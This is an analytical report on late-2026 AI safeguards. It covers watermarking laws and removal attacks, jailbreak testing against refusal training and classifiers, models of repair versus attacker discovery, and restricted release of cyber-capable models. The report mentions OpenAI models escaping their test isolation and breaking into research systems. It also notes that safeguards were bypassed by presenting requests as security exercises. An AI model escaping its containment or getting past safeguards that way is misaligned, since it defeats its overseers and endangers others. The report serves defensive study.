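### Marking laws in late 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since August 2 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and older systems had until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

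The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that no existing technique meets all four criteria. A voluntary code of practice published in June therefore combines several. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says that most content needs at least two layers of marking, in practice a watermark and signed metadata (information stored in the file with the content). Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. At the 65% favoured share used in the green-list example, a 150-word text scores only about 3.7 before any editing, which leaves little room for rewriting.

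About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The European Commission's list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models. It does not include Midjourney or Stability AI, which make image generators. However, the legal duty applies to any provider that offers a generative system in the EU, whether or not it has signed.

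California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) says it covers publicly accessible services with more than one million monthly visitors or users. These services must put a hidden mark in their content and offer users a visible one. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* adds that the act covers images, video and audio but not text, and carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires the hidden mark to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that is hard to reconcile with an attack that takes half a second.

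| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| August 2, 2026 | The EU duty begins for new systems, and California's act takes effect |
| December 2, 2026 | The EU duty extends to systems already on the market |
| January 1, 2027 | In California, large platforms must let users inspect provenance data, and sites that host AI models may not knowingly offer generators that don't mark their output |
| February 2, 2027 | Signatories of the EU code must make their watermark detectors interoperable |
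| 2028 | California's rules reach cameras and other recording devices |

Of these, only the rule for hosting sites deals directly with open-weight generators, though it can't affect copies people have already downloaded.

### Signed records for authentic media

Signed provenance records use cryptography instead of a hidden pattern. Under C2PA, an open standard that camera makers, software companies and AI developers use, a device or program attaches a record of how it made or edited a file and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. If somebody changes the file's contents without adding a new signed entry, they no longer match the record.

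Forging a signed provenance record requires a trusted signing key or a way to misuse a device that holds one, so cheaper chips don't make forgery much easier. But the record is easy to delete, and Anthropic warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. A signed record is therefore a weak label for AI content, because the content's maker may want to hide where it came from.

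A newspaper or a court witness, by contrast, wants the provenance record on authentic media to survive, and a forger can't add a valid one just by deleting something. Signed records could therefore gradually lead people to look for pictures that somebody can vouch for instead of trying to identify fakes. This works only once enough cameras and publishers take part, because until then most genuine pictures will have no record either. A signature also can't show that a scene was real, since a trusted camera can photograph a fake image on a screen.

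Signatures expire too, though slowly. Most signatures in use today rely on RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms that NIST will deprecate after 2030. An archive that needs to prove a photograph's origin in 2040 will have to add quantum-resistant signatures before the old ones become forgeable.

### Layered marks and changing keys

Combining a watermark with provenance metadata helps most against accidental loss. A screenshot destroys metadata but may leave the watermark intact, while heavy compression may damage the watermark in a file that keeps its metadata. If ordinary sharing destroyed metadata 60% of the time and the watermark 10% of the time, independently, 94% of files would keep at least one of the two. The combination adds little against someone trying to remove both, because rebuilding an image to remove its watermark normally produces a new file without the old metadata. Bulychev and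 colleagues found that adding a second watermark may even erase the first.

A provider can also change its watermark key regularly. If a key leaks, or someone learns to forge marks from old samples, only content from one period becomes doubtful. But the detector must still try every old key, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. With monthly keys for ten years, a threshold of 4.2 would wrongly flag about one unmarked passage in 600 instead of one in 75,000. Restoring the original rate would mean raising the threshold to about 5.2, so a text with a 65% favoured share would need roughly 300 words instead of 200.

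New keys do nothing against MarkNull or re-watermarking, which work without the key. Keeping secret which small changes would remove a watermark may help more. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, found that some watermarks in the starting noise reveal these changes, letting an attacker succeed with up to 15 times less distortion than random noise would need. They hid this information with a secret transformation and proved that, under certain conditions, no attacker could then do better than adding random noise. Distortion here means change to the starting noise, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who rebuilds a similar picture from very different noise.

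### Matching against a provider's logs

A provider can keep a fingerprint of everything its system generates, instead of hiding a mark in it, and compare suspicious content with the collection. The fingerprint summarises what an image looks like, so it may still match after an attack that removes a watermark but preserves the picture. To avoid a match, the attacker would have to change the content noticeably or find a weakness in the fingerprint.

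A 32-byte fingerprint for each of a billion images a day would take about 12 terabytes a year, so storage isn't a serious obstacle. Privacy is a bigger problem, particularly for text, because matching a rewritten passage may require the provider to keep the original, including conversations that users expected it to delete. Matching must also be very strict, because loose matching would produce false matches among billions of entries. The first draft of the EU code required fingerprinting or logging where necessary, but Freshfields notes that the final version makes both optional.

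Like watermarks, logs cover only one provider's output, and people who run their own models won't keep any. But logs are probably the best backup for hosted generators, because the provider can improve its matching method after the content has spread.

### Content already in circulation

A provider can put a stronger watermark on new images, but it can't update the mark on copies people have already saved to their own devices. If removal becomes easier in 2028, it becomes easier for images marked in 2026 too. The *X* in Mosca's inequality is therefore how long the label has to remain readable, which might be a few weeks for a fake election video but decades for archived material.

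Replacing a watermarking method also takes time. Scott Aaronson proposed the approach behind Claude's text watermark in 2022, DeepMind published its version in 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in August 2026. Extending an existing method to more models was much faster. By December, Anthropic listed text watermarking for 19 Claude models, most of them released before the EU duty began. The mark may be unreliable on six of these when customers change certain settings. Text that those models produced earlier stays unmarked, and the EU rules don't require anyone to mark it retroactively, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

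Platforms can partly solve the problem by checking files for a watermark at upload and saving the result. That record remains even if attackers later learn to remove the watermark from other copies. Forensic detectors can also improve after an attack, since investigators can train new ones on examples of it.

### What a removable mark can still do

Many image watermarks already fail against a determined deceiver with the right software. They can still label the large amount of AI content whose makers have no reason to hide its origin, such as advertisements, illustrations and jokes. If services that mark their output produced 90% of AI images, and 95% of their users left the marks alone, about 86% of AI images would carry a label. These labels would help people searching for real photographs and developers who want to keep AI output out of their training data.

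The remaining 14% would include most of the deliberate deceptions, so a missing mark should never count as evidence that a picture is genuine. Widespread labelling could lead more people to trust unlabelled pictures, as they get used to seeing labels on AI content.

Labelling ordinary content has its own expiry date, which depends more on how convenient removal is than on attack cost. That date would arrive when software removes labels by default, for example because a popular photo app rebuilds every picture it saves. At half a second per image, computing time would no longer prevent this.

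## Refusal training and misuse filters in hosted models

Developers can repair a hosted model's safeguards after release, which they can't do with the watermark on a saved image, so the cost of an attack can rise as well as fall. The direction depends on whether developers repair weaknesses faster than attackers find new ones.

### Refusal as a learned habit

Most developers teach refusal partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making a poison, the model learns to refuse similar requests. In adversarial training, developers also invent attacks and train the model to resist them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and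 that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for every real-world use.

This training changes how the model responds to requests that look dangerous, but it doesn't remove the model's information about poisons, so a jailbreak doesn't have to supply any. AISI found that its universal jailbreaks produced prohibited answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

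Some jailbreaks make a model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a test of hard science questions with four options each. It scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score 25%, so the first jailbreak preserved about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second preserved little of it. The researchers expect attackers to find jailbreaks that do less damage, and AISI's result suggests that skilled attackers already have, so planners should assume that a jailbroken model keeps its full abilities.

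### The UK institute's timed tests

AISI measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, it tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. The experts jailbroke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for the later one. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

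Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the people who attack systems to test them), gave more of these times in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two systems released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

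The fortyfold difference between the two systems is not a growth rate. If the effort had kept rising fortyfold every six months, the next system would have taken about 280 hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Six hours may still be an improvement, since hacking has usually had weaker protection than biology, but it shows no sign of fortyfold growth. Seven hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs only $700, although few amateurs could find an expert willing to do the work.

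Developers' own figures show slower progress. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of prompt injection, in which attackers give a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, fell slightly between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent and equally likely to work, each would have about a 6.7% chance of success.

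More capable models aren't much harder to break. AISI measured models' robustness using attacks from a public competition and compared it with their scores on a science test. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains in robustness to companies' deliberate investment in defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if a weaker monitor can't follow everything it writes.

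Some people expect this to change. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The weakest model in the selector* predicts that an AI will eventually understand its own goals well enough that no human can manipulate it. The science test is also a crude measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges. But the evidence so far suggests that developers can't rely on the next model's intelligence for protection.

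### Filters around the model

Since 2025 several developers have added safeguards around their models, so an attacker who gets past the refusals must also get past these. One such safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples that follow written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

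The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, from early 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's automated tests, according to the AI testing company Promptfoo. But participants in a public trial that February found a universal jailbreak within a week. The classifiers also added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

That version judged the user's message and the model's answer separately, and attackers learned to write exchanges in which neither looked dangerous on its own. The successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe judges the answer together with the request. It works in two stages to save money. A simple formula called a linear probe converts the model's activations (the numbers it computes while writing an answer) into a danger score. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation.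 For one open-weight model, the paper reports that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to miss different attacks, whereas two ordinary classifiers share more of their mistakes.

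The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
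| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the clearest result. If the older design still added 23% to the cost of running a model, the newest would add less than 1%. The improvement in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest. At the oldest design's rate, they would expect to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time.

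The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The paper compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for the original system, but the rate for the paper's own version of the older design was only 0.073%.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in similar detail. By the rule of three, finding one should take more than about 580 hours on average. However, the design without a probe also survived its bounty programme, in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack it. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. The 580-hour lower bound therefore applies only to the people and methods in the test.

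Account checks work differently because they count failed attempts. If a developer bans an account after ten suspicious messages, an attacker who needs 71 attempts will use up about seven accounts. Each new account costs little unless the developer also verifies identity or payment details. A jailbreak that no filter detects won't trigger a ban.

### The race between repair and discovery

The expiry formula needs one change for safeguards that developers maintain. Suppose better attack methods make a jailbreak *f* times cheaper to find each year, while repairs make it *g* times more expensive. The time to expiry is then

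ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*f*/*g*)

if *f* is larger than *g*. Otherwise the safeguard never expires gradually, though a sudden break can still defeat it.

If an attack costs $50,000, the attacker has $10,000, and the cost falls tenfold each year, a safeguard that is never repaired expires in about eight months. If repairs raise the cost threefold each year, the safeguard lasts 16 months. If they raise it tenfold, the cost stays at $50,000 for as long as the developer keeps making them. A developer that cuts its safeguards team therefore brings the expiry date forward, even if attackers learn nothing new.

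Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repair is enough. They begin with a fixed list of *N* possible attacks and three assumptions: testers always have at least a chance *ε* of finding each remaining attack in a round of testing, every repair works, and later updates never undo it. The chance that any attack remains after *t* rounds is then at most

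*N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*

If there are a million possible attacks and testers have a 1% chance of finding each one per round, they need about 1,680 rounds to be 95% confident that none remain. With a hundred million attacks, they would need only about 2,140 rounds, but halving the chance of finding each attack would double the number of rounds. The amount of testing needed therefore depends much more on the attacks that testers rarely find than on the total number of attacks.

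Repairs that cover a whole family of attacks save the most time. Suppose testers pick at random from 1,000 attacks. They need about 7,500 tests on average to repair them all if each repair blocks only one attack, but about 29 if the attacks belong to ten families of equal size and each repair blocks a whole family.

### When the list of attacks keeps growing

The list of possible attacks on a real service isn't fixed. A model that can take in longer documents or use new tools also gives attackers more to work with. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar assumptions, testers will still eventually repair each particular attack but may never have repaired them all.

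A planner should therefore ask how many weaknesses are open at any one time. If new features add four a month and the developer takes an average of three months to find and repair each one, about 12 will be open. Cutting the delay to one month reduces that to about four. If new features then add weaknesses twice as fast, the number rises to about eight, even though the average delay is still one month.

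Old attacks can also work on new models when developers fail to carry over earlier repairs. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer can avoid this by testing every new release against all the attacks it has already patched. Majumdar and Chavan suggest including harmless requests in the same test, because otherwise a filter could pass by blocking everything.

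### When attackers give up

The paper also asks how good a defence must be before attacking it stops being worthwhile. It uses a Stackelberg model, a game in which the defender commits to a level of spending and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Let *m* be the rate at which the defender discovers a weakness before anyone exploits it, and *μ* the rate at which it repairs one that an attacker is already using. The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time that an exploit works, pays *c* per unit of searching, and finds weaknesses at a rate *r* per unit of searching. A rational attacker gives up when

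*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*c*

Below that point, the chance of a successful attack is 1 − √(*mμc*/*vr*). In the paper's illustration, *v* is 4 and the other variables are 1, so the chance is 50%. Doubling the speed of repair lowers it to 29%, because the attacker expects to profit for less time and so searches less. Doubling the rate of discovery as well deters the attacker completely.

By the same inequality, if automated search with AI makes attackers ten times better at finding weaknesses, the defender must increase *m* × *μ* tenfold to keep them away. More capable models also raise *v*, because a successful attack gives access to something more valuable. AISI's automated technique of February 2026 showed that such searches can beat the best-defended systems. Davies says that attackers have responded to every improvement in defences with more sophisticated methods.

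Defenders can automate their searches too. They have some advantages, because they can test a model before release, search without risking an account ban, and see what attackers are trying. If automation raised *m* as much as *r*, the balance would stay the same. Nobody has measured which side gains more.

The model's numbers are illustrative, and its assumption about profit doesn't fit every attacker. A criminal who runs scams through a jailbroken chatbot loses income when the developer repairs the weakness, but someone who wants one recipe may have it within an hour. Fast repair helps most against projects that need many exchanges with the chatbot, the kind of misuse that universal jailbreaks make possible. To stop someone who needs a single answer, the developer has to find the weakness before the attacker does.

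### Finding out about jailbreaks

Developers can't fix weaknesses they don't know about, and many make reporting difficult. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's programme bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without permission. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply.

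Google has argued that bounties are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because these take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, a good reporting channel is an inexpensive way to speed up repairs. AISI's tests with OpenAI and Anthropic lend this view some support, since the tests uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities and led to concrete fixes.

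Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse to send each report to every affected company, as a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software flaws since 1988. This would help when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because existing agreements may prevent a researcher from reporting it to a second company.

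Attackers also have a reason to hold back. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* points out that using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to find and fix, so an attacker may save a good one for a more capable model. A month without detected attacks therefore doesn't show that the safeguards are working. Waiting is risky for the attacker, though, because the developer may fix the weakness independently. If the chance of that is 10% each month, the jailbreak has only a 28% chance of surviving a year.

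### What maintenance cannot fix

Improving the newest model doesn't protect older ones that remain available. The median OpenAI or Anthropic model has stayed in service for about 1.5 years, according to *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, though both companies have recently been retiring models faster. If a company releases a model every six months and keeps each one available for 18 months, it has three generations to defend at a time. The design company ZURB reports that Anthropic left Claude Opus 4.6 available after the model produced banned content in ten out of ten tries.

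Developers can put a newer classifier in front of an old model, but they have to train a new probe for it, because a probe depends on a specific model's activations. This work is most urgent soon after a successor comes out, because open-weight models match hosted ones within about two to seven months. After that, an old hosted model offers a misuser little that an open-weight model doesn't, so retiring it prevents much less misuse, though it still simplifies the developer's work.

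Rival models with weaker safeguards are a larger problem, since misusers can switch to them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found in its July 2026 test belongs to a known class with an existing defence, so the developers of these models could catch up without new research. Governments could encourage them by buying only models that meet a minimum standard.

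In some subjects, a filter can't separate harmful requests from honest ones. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that the jailbreak couldn't be fixed, because a model that can write secure code must also understand insecure code. He saw only two options for Anthropic, which were to permit requests involving insecure code or to make the model much less useful to programmers. Anthropic later restored access, so a workable compromise existed for that jailbreak. The general problem remains, because thousands of programmers look for flaws in software every day, while few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a biological weapon.

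### What should replace refusal as the main barrier

Refusal training is worth keeping because it is cheap and stops casual requests, but it shouldn't be the main barrier to anything that could cause mass harm. The table lists the safeguards that should replace it in that role, starting with those that burden honest users least.

| Order | Layer | Cost to honest users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Probes and classifiers that judge the whole exchange | About one refusal in 2,000 messages |
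| 2 | Open reporting, fast repair and retesting of old attacks | Extra refusals when a repair is too broad |
| 3 | The same filters on older models, or retirement | Businesses must retest or rebuild their products |
| 4 | Monitoring of accounts over time, with bans | Less privacy and some wrongful bans |
| 5 | Verified access to the most dangerous abilities | Identity checks, delays and exclusion |

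Filters come first because they already work on a commercial service and now cost very little to run. Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handles 100 million messages a day would refuse 50,000 of them, most of them probably from honest people. Refusals also affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist may be refused much more often than a novelist.

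Reporting and repair come next because without them a filter starts to lose its effect as soon as attackers study it. Developers should extend both to older models before they increase surveillance, since a user banned from the newest model may otherwise get the same help from an older one.

Account monitoring can catch people who spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking conversations, which a filter that sees one exchange at a time will miss. This requires the developer to keep and analyse users' conversations for longer. Users should be able to appeal bans, because security researchers and attackers can send very similar messages.

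Verified access is last because it excludes people who have done nothing wrong, but for hacking it may be the only layer that can tell a defender from an attacker. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved researchers models with fewer restrictions. ZURB reports that several of these researchers, all outside the United States and Europe, suddenly lost access to one tier. OpenAI called it a technical error and told them to verify their identities again.

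## Restricted release and the time it buys

A developer can apply verified access to a whole model by releasing it only to chosen organisations. This restricted release works as a safeguard until anyone can download an equally capable model. That date depends on how quickly other companies build such a model and whether they publish the weights, so better filters can't delay it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

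Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, call it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) entirely without human help. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. About 40 organisations had access by early May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

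Defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Somebody then has to write a fix for each flaw and get it to users. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got through 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days with Mythos. That is about 14 times its usual pace, but Mozilla can send updates straight to its users, while a hospital running old equipment can't update its systems that easily.

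Attackers were closer to this ability than a list of 40 organisations suggests. In AISI's tests, Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI offered its model to defenders more widely. How long a restricted release delays attackers therefore depends on other hosted models as well as open-weight ones, though companies can at least monitor hosted models for misuse.

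In June, Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. These filters replaced much of the protection that the access list had provided in April. The US government restricted Fable 5 that month because a jailbreak had got past them.

### An open-weight model catches up

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months", as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported. eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* reported that Anthropic put its lead over open models at about 6 to 18 months.

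Both estimates were probably too long. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Those two weeks ended 143 days, or less than five months, after the Mythos announcement. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

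Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its description of a rival's model as dangerous needs some checking. Barry measured a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Counting back that far from the release of the model's weights gives a date before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may not quite match Mythos Preview.

Attackers don't need an exact equal of the restricted model, though. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Firefox tests in which GLM-5.3 built attacks for about $1,000 each, the fastest in 12 hours. The research cost more than $100,000 in total, including the test environment and preliminary work, so the first attack was much more expensive than the sixth. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack.

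Z.ai had said it would use the two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Fasano and colleagues then used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Ament and colleagues described their work to the model as a security exercise and never triggered a refusal. The delay gave defenders two more weeks but did little to make the released model safer.

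### The October disclosures

On October 21 OpenAI published a set of policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may be short-lived. This is close to what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, the companies that run models and the organisations that use them to secure their own systems. It also wants governments to pay for modernising defences that have been poor for decades.

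An access list controls who can use a model, but it doesn't stop the model from causing harm inside the company that built it. The proposals discuss an accident in which OpenAI's models, during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, escaped the environment meant to isolate them. The models broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, acknowledged that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world.

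On the same day as OpenAI's proposals, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, released an emergency fix for two critical flaws. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that researchers had planned to disclose the flaws on October 22, but somebody leaked their existence on October 20. PHP announced that evening that a fix would arrive about 18 and a half hours later. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the fix arrived.

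The fix covered only the four versions of PHP that its developers still support. About 884,000 internet-facing machines reported an older version, 59% of those that reported a version. The count doesn't show how many of them were vulnerable, but if the flaws affect old versions, a fast fix doesn't protect these machines until their owners upgrade.

Administrators of GitLab, a system that programmers use to store and manage code, had to update it twice in October. The first update, on October 12, fixed a flaw of the highest severity but didn't cover a second flaw that was equally severe (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026). The second flaw was present in 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

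Even an administrator who updated promptly could remain exposed. The Alpine Linux project upgraded GitLab but not Ruby, the programming language underneath it, which still contained the flaw. The project rebuilt its server after an attempted attack, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

The table compares these repair times with the times attackers needed. The September figures come from Arghire (2026), *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, and Fadilpašić (2026), *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*. The figures for Firefox updates and business software come from Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of 18 fixes from early 2026.

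| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 turns published Firefox fixes into an attack | 12 hours at the fastest, and less than 2 days each time |
| PHP announces its flaws, then releases the fix | About 18.5 hours |
| GitLab discloses a flaw in September, then attackers start using it | 1 day |
| US federal agencies' deadline to patch GitLab in September | 3 days |
| Mozilla publishes a Firefox fix, then ships it to users | 19 days (median) |
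| Businesses repair flaws in their own systems | Typically many weeks or months |

Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, which is a big improvement on 19 days but may still be too slow. If fixes become public at random times and ship in the next weekly update, they wait 3.5 days on average, and 71% wait more than two days.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that people were calling the month "Black October" and treats it as when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to materialise. The timing fits, since GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months. But a surge in disclosures doesn't show who found the flaws or whether they used AI. Defenders using AI to clear out old bugs could also cause a surge, because they disclose the flaws they fix. Successful attacks on unpatched systems are better evidence of harm, and there were some attempts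 at these. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) describes attacks on security equipment whose owners had left its control pages open to the internet.

### How much time defenders needed

In June 2026 an Anthropic security officer reportedly expected open models to catch up in 7 to 10 months, followed by about 18 hard months. If the hard months end when defenders have finished adapting, adaptation will take 25 to 28 months from June, and restricted release will protect defenders for only the first 7 to 10.

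If an open model arrives in January 2027 and the job takes 25 months, defenders would have had to start in December 2024. The start date is the same if the model arrives in April 2027 and the job takes 28 months, because both versions leave the work 18 months short. By Mosca's reasoning, defenders were already late when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that made the work urgent, 16 months after that start date.

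Toner wants better forecasts of specific capabilities because a buffer that starts when a company announces a model can't be longer than the open-weight lag, which AISI measured at only four to seven months. If testers can tell a year ahead that models will soon build exploits by themselves, the useful time roughly triples.

The other solution is to work faster. Finishing 25 months of work in 7 means going 3.6 times as fast, and finishing 28 months in 10 means 2.8 times. Mozilla's reported fourteenfold burst was well above both, though it covered only one month and one product. But the hard months will last until the slowest organisations finish their upgrades, and giving Mozilla a better model doesn't speed those up. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* points to water, electricity and local government services, which often have few staff, small budgets and ageing systems.

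During an 18-month shortfall, some users will be exposed for longer than others, depending on how quickly their software is updated. Firefox users can be safe again within days of a fix, while some machines running old versions of PHP may never get one. Participants in a restricted release won't have time to fix everything, so they should start with widely used software that its owners can't quickly update. They can postpone work on browser bugs that automatic updates will repair.

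### What a delay is worth

Developers can also try to gain time by slowing down. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pre-training would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. Anthropic delayed it mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

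*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the benefit. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model of AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

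Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. The delay may set Anthropic back six weeks in a close race, but it postpones the danger for the public by only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of those 42 days.

The benefit of a delay is the number of days gained multiplied by the work defenders do each day. If they are fixing 20 serious weaknesses a day, three more days let them fix 60, while delaying the danger by the full six weeks would let them fix 840. If they are fixing none, neither delay helps. Three days is about half of one percent of an 18-month shortfall.

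Repeated delays gain more time than a single delay because they accumulate over several generations of models. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

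| Delay | What it postpones | By how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks, once, before pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14 days for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60 days for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
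| 60 to 90 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
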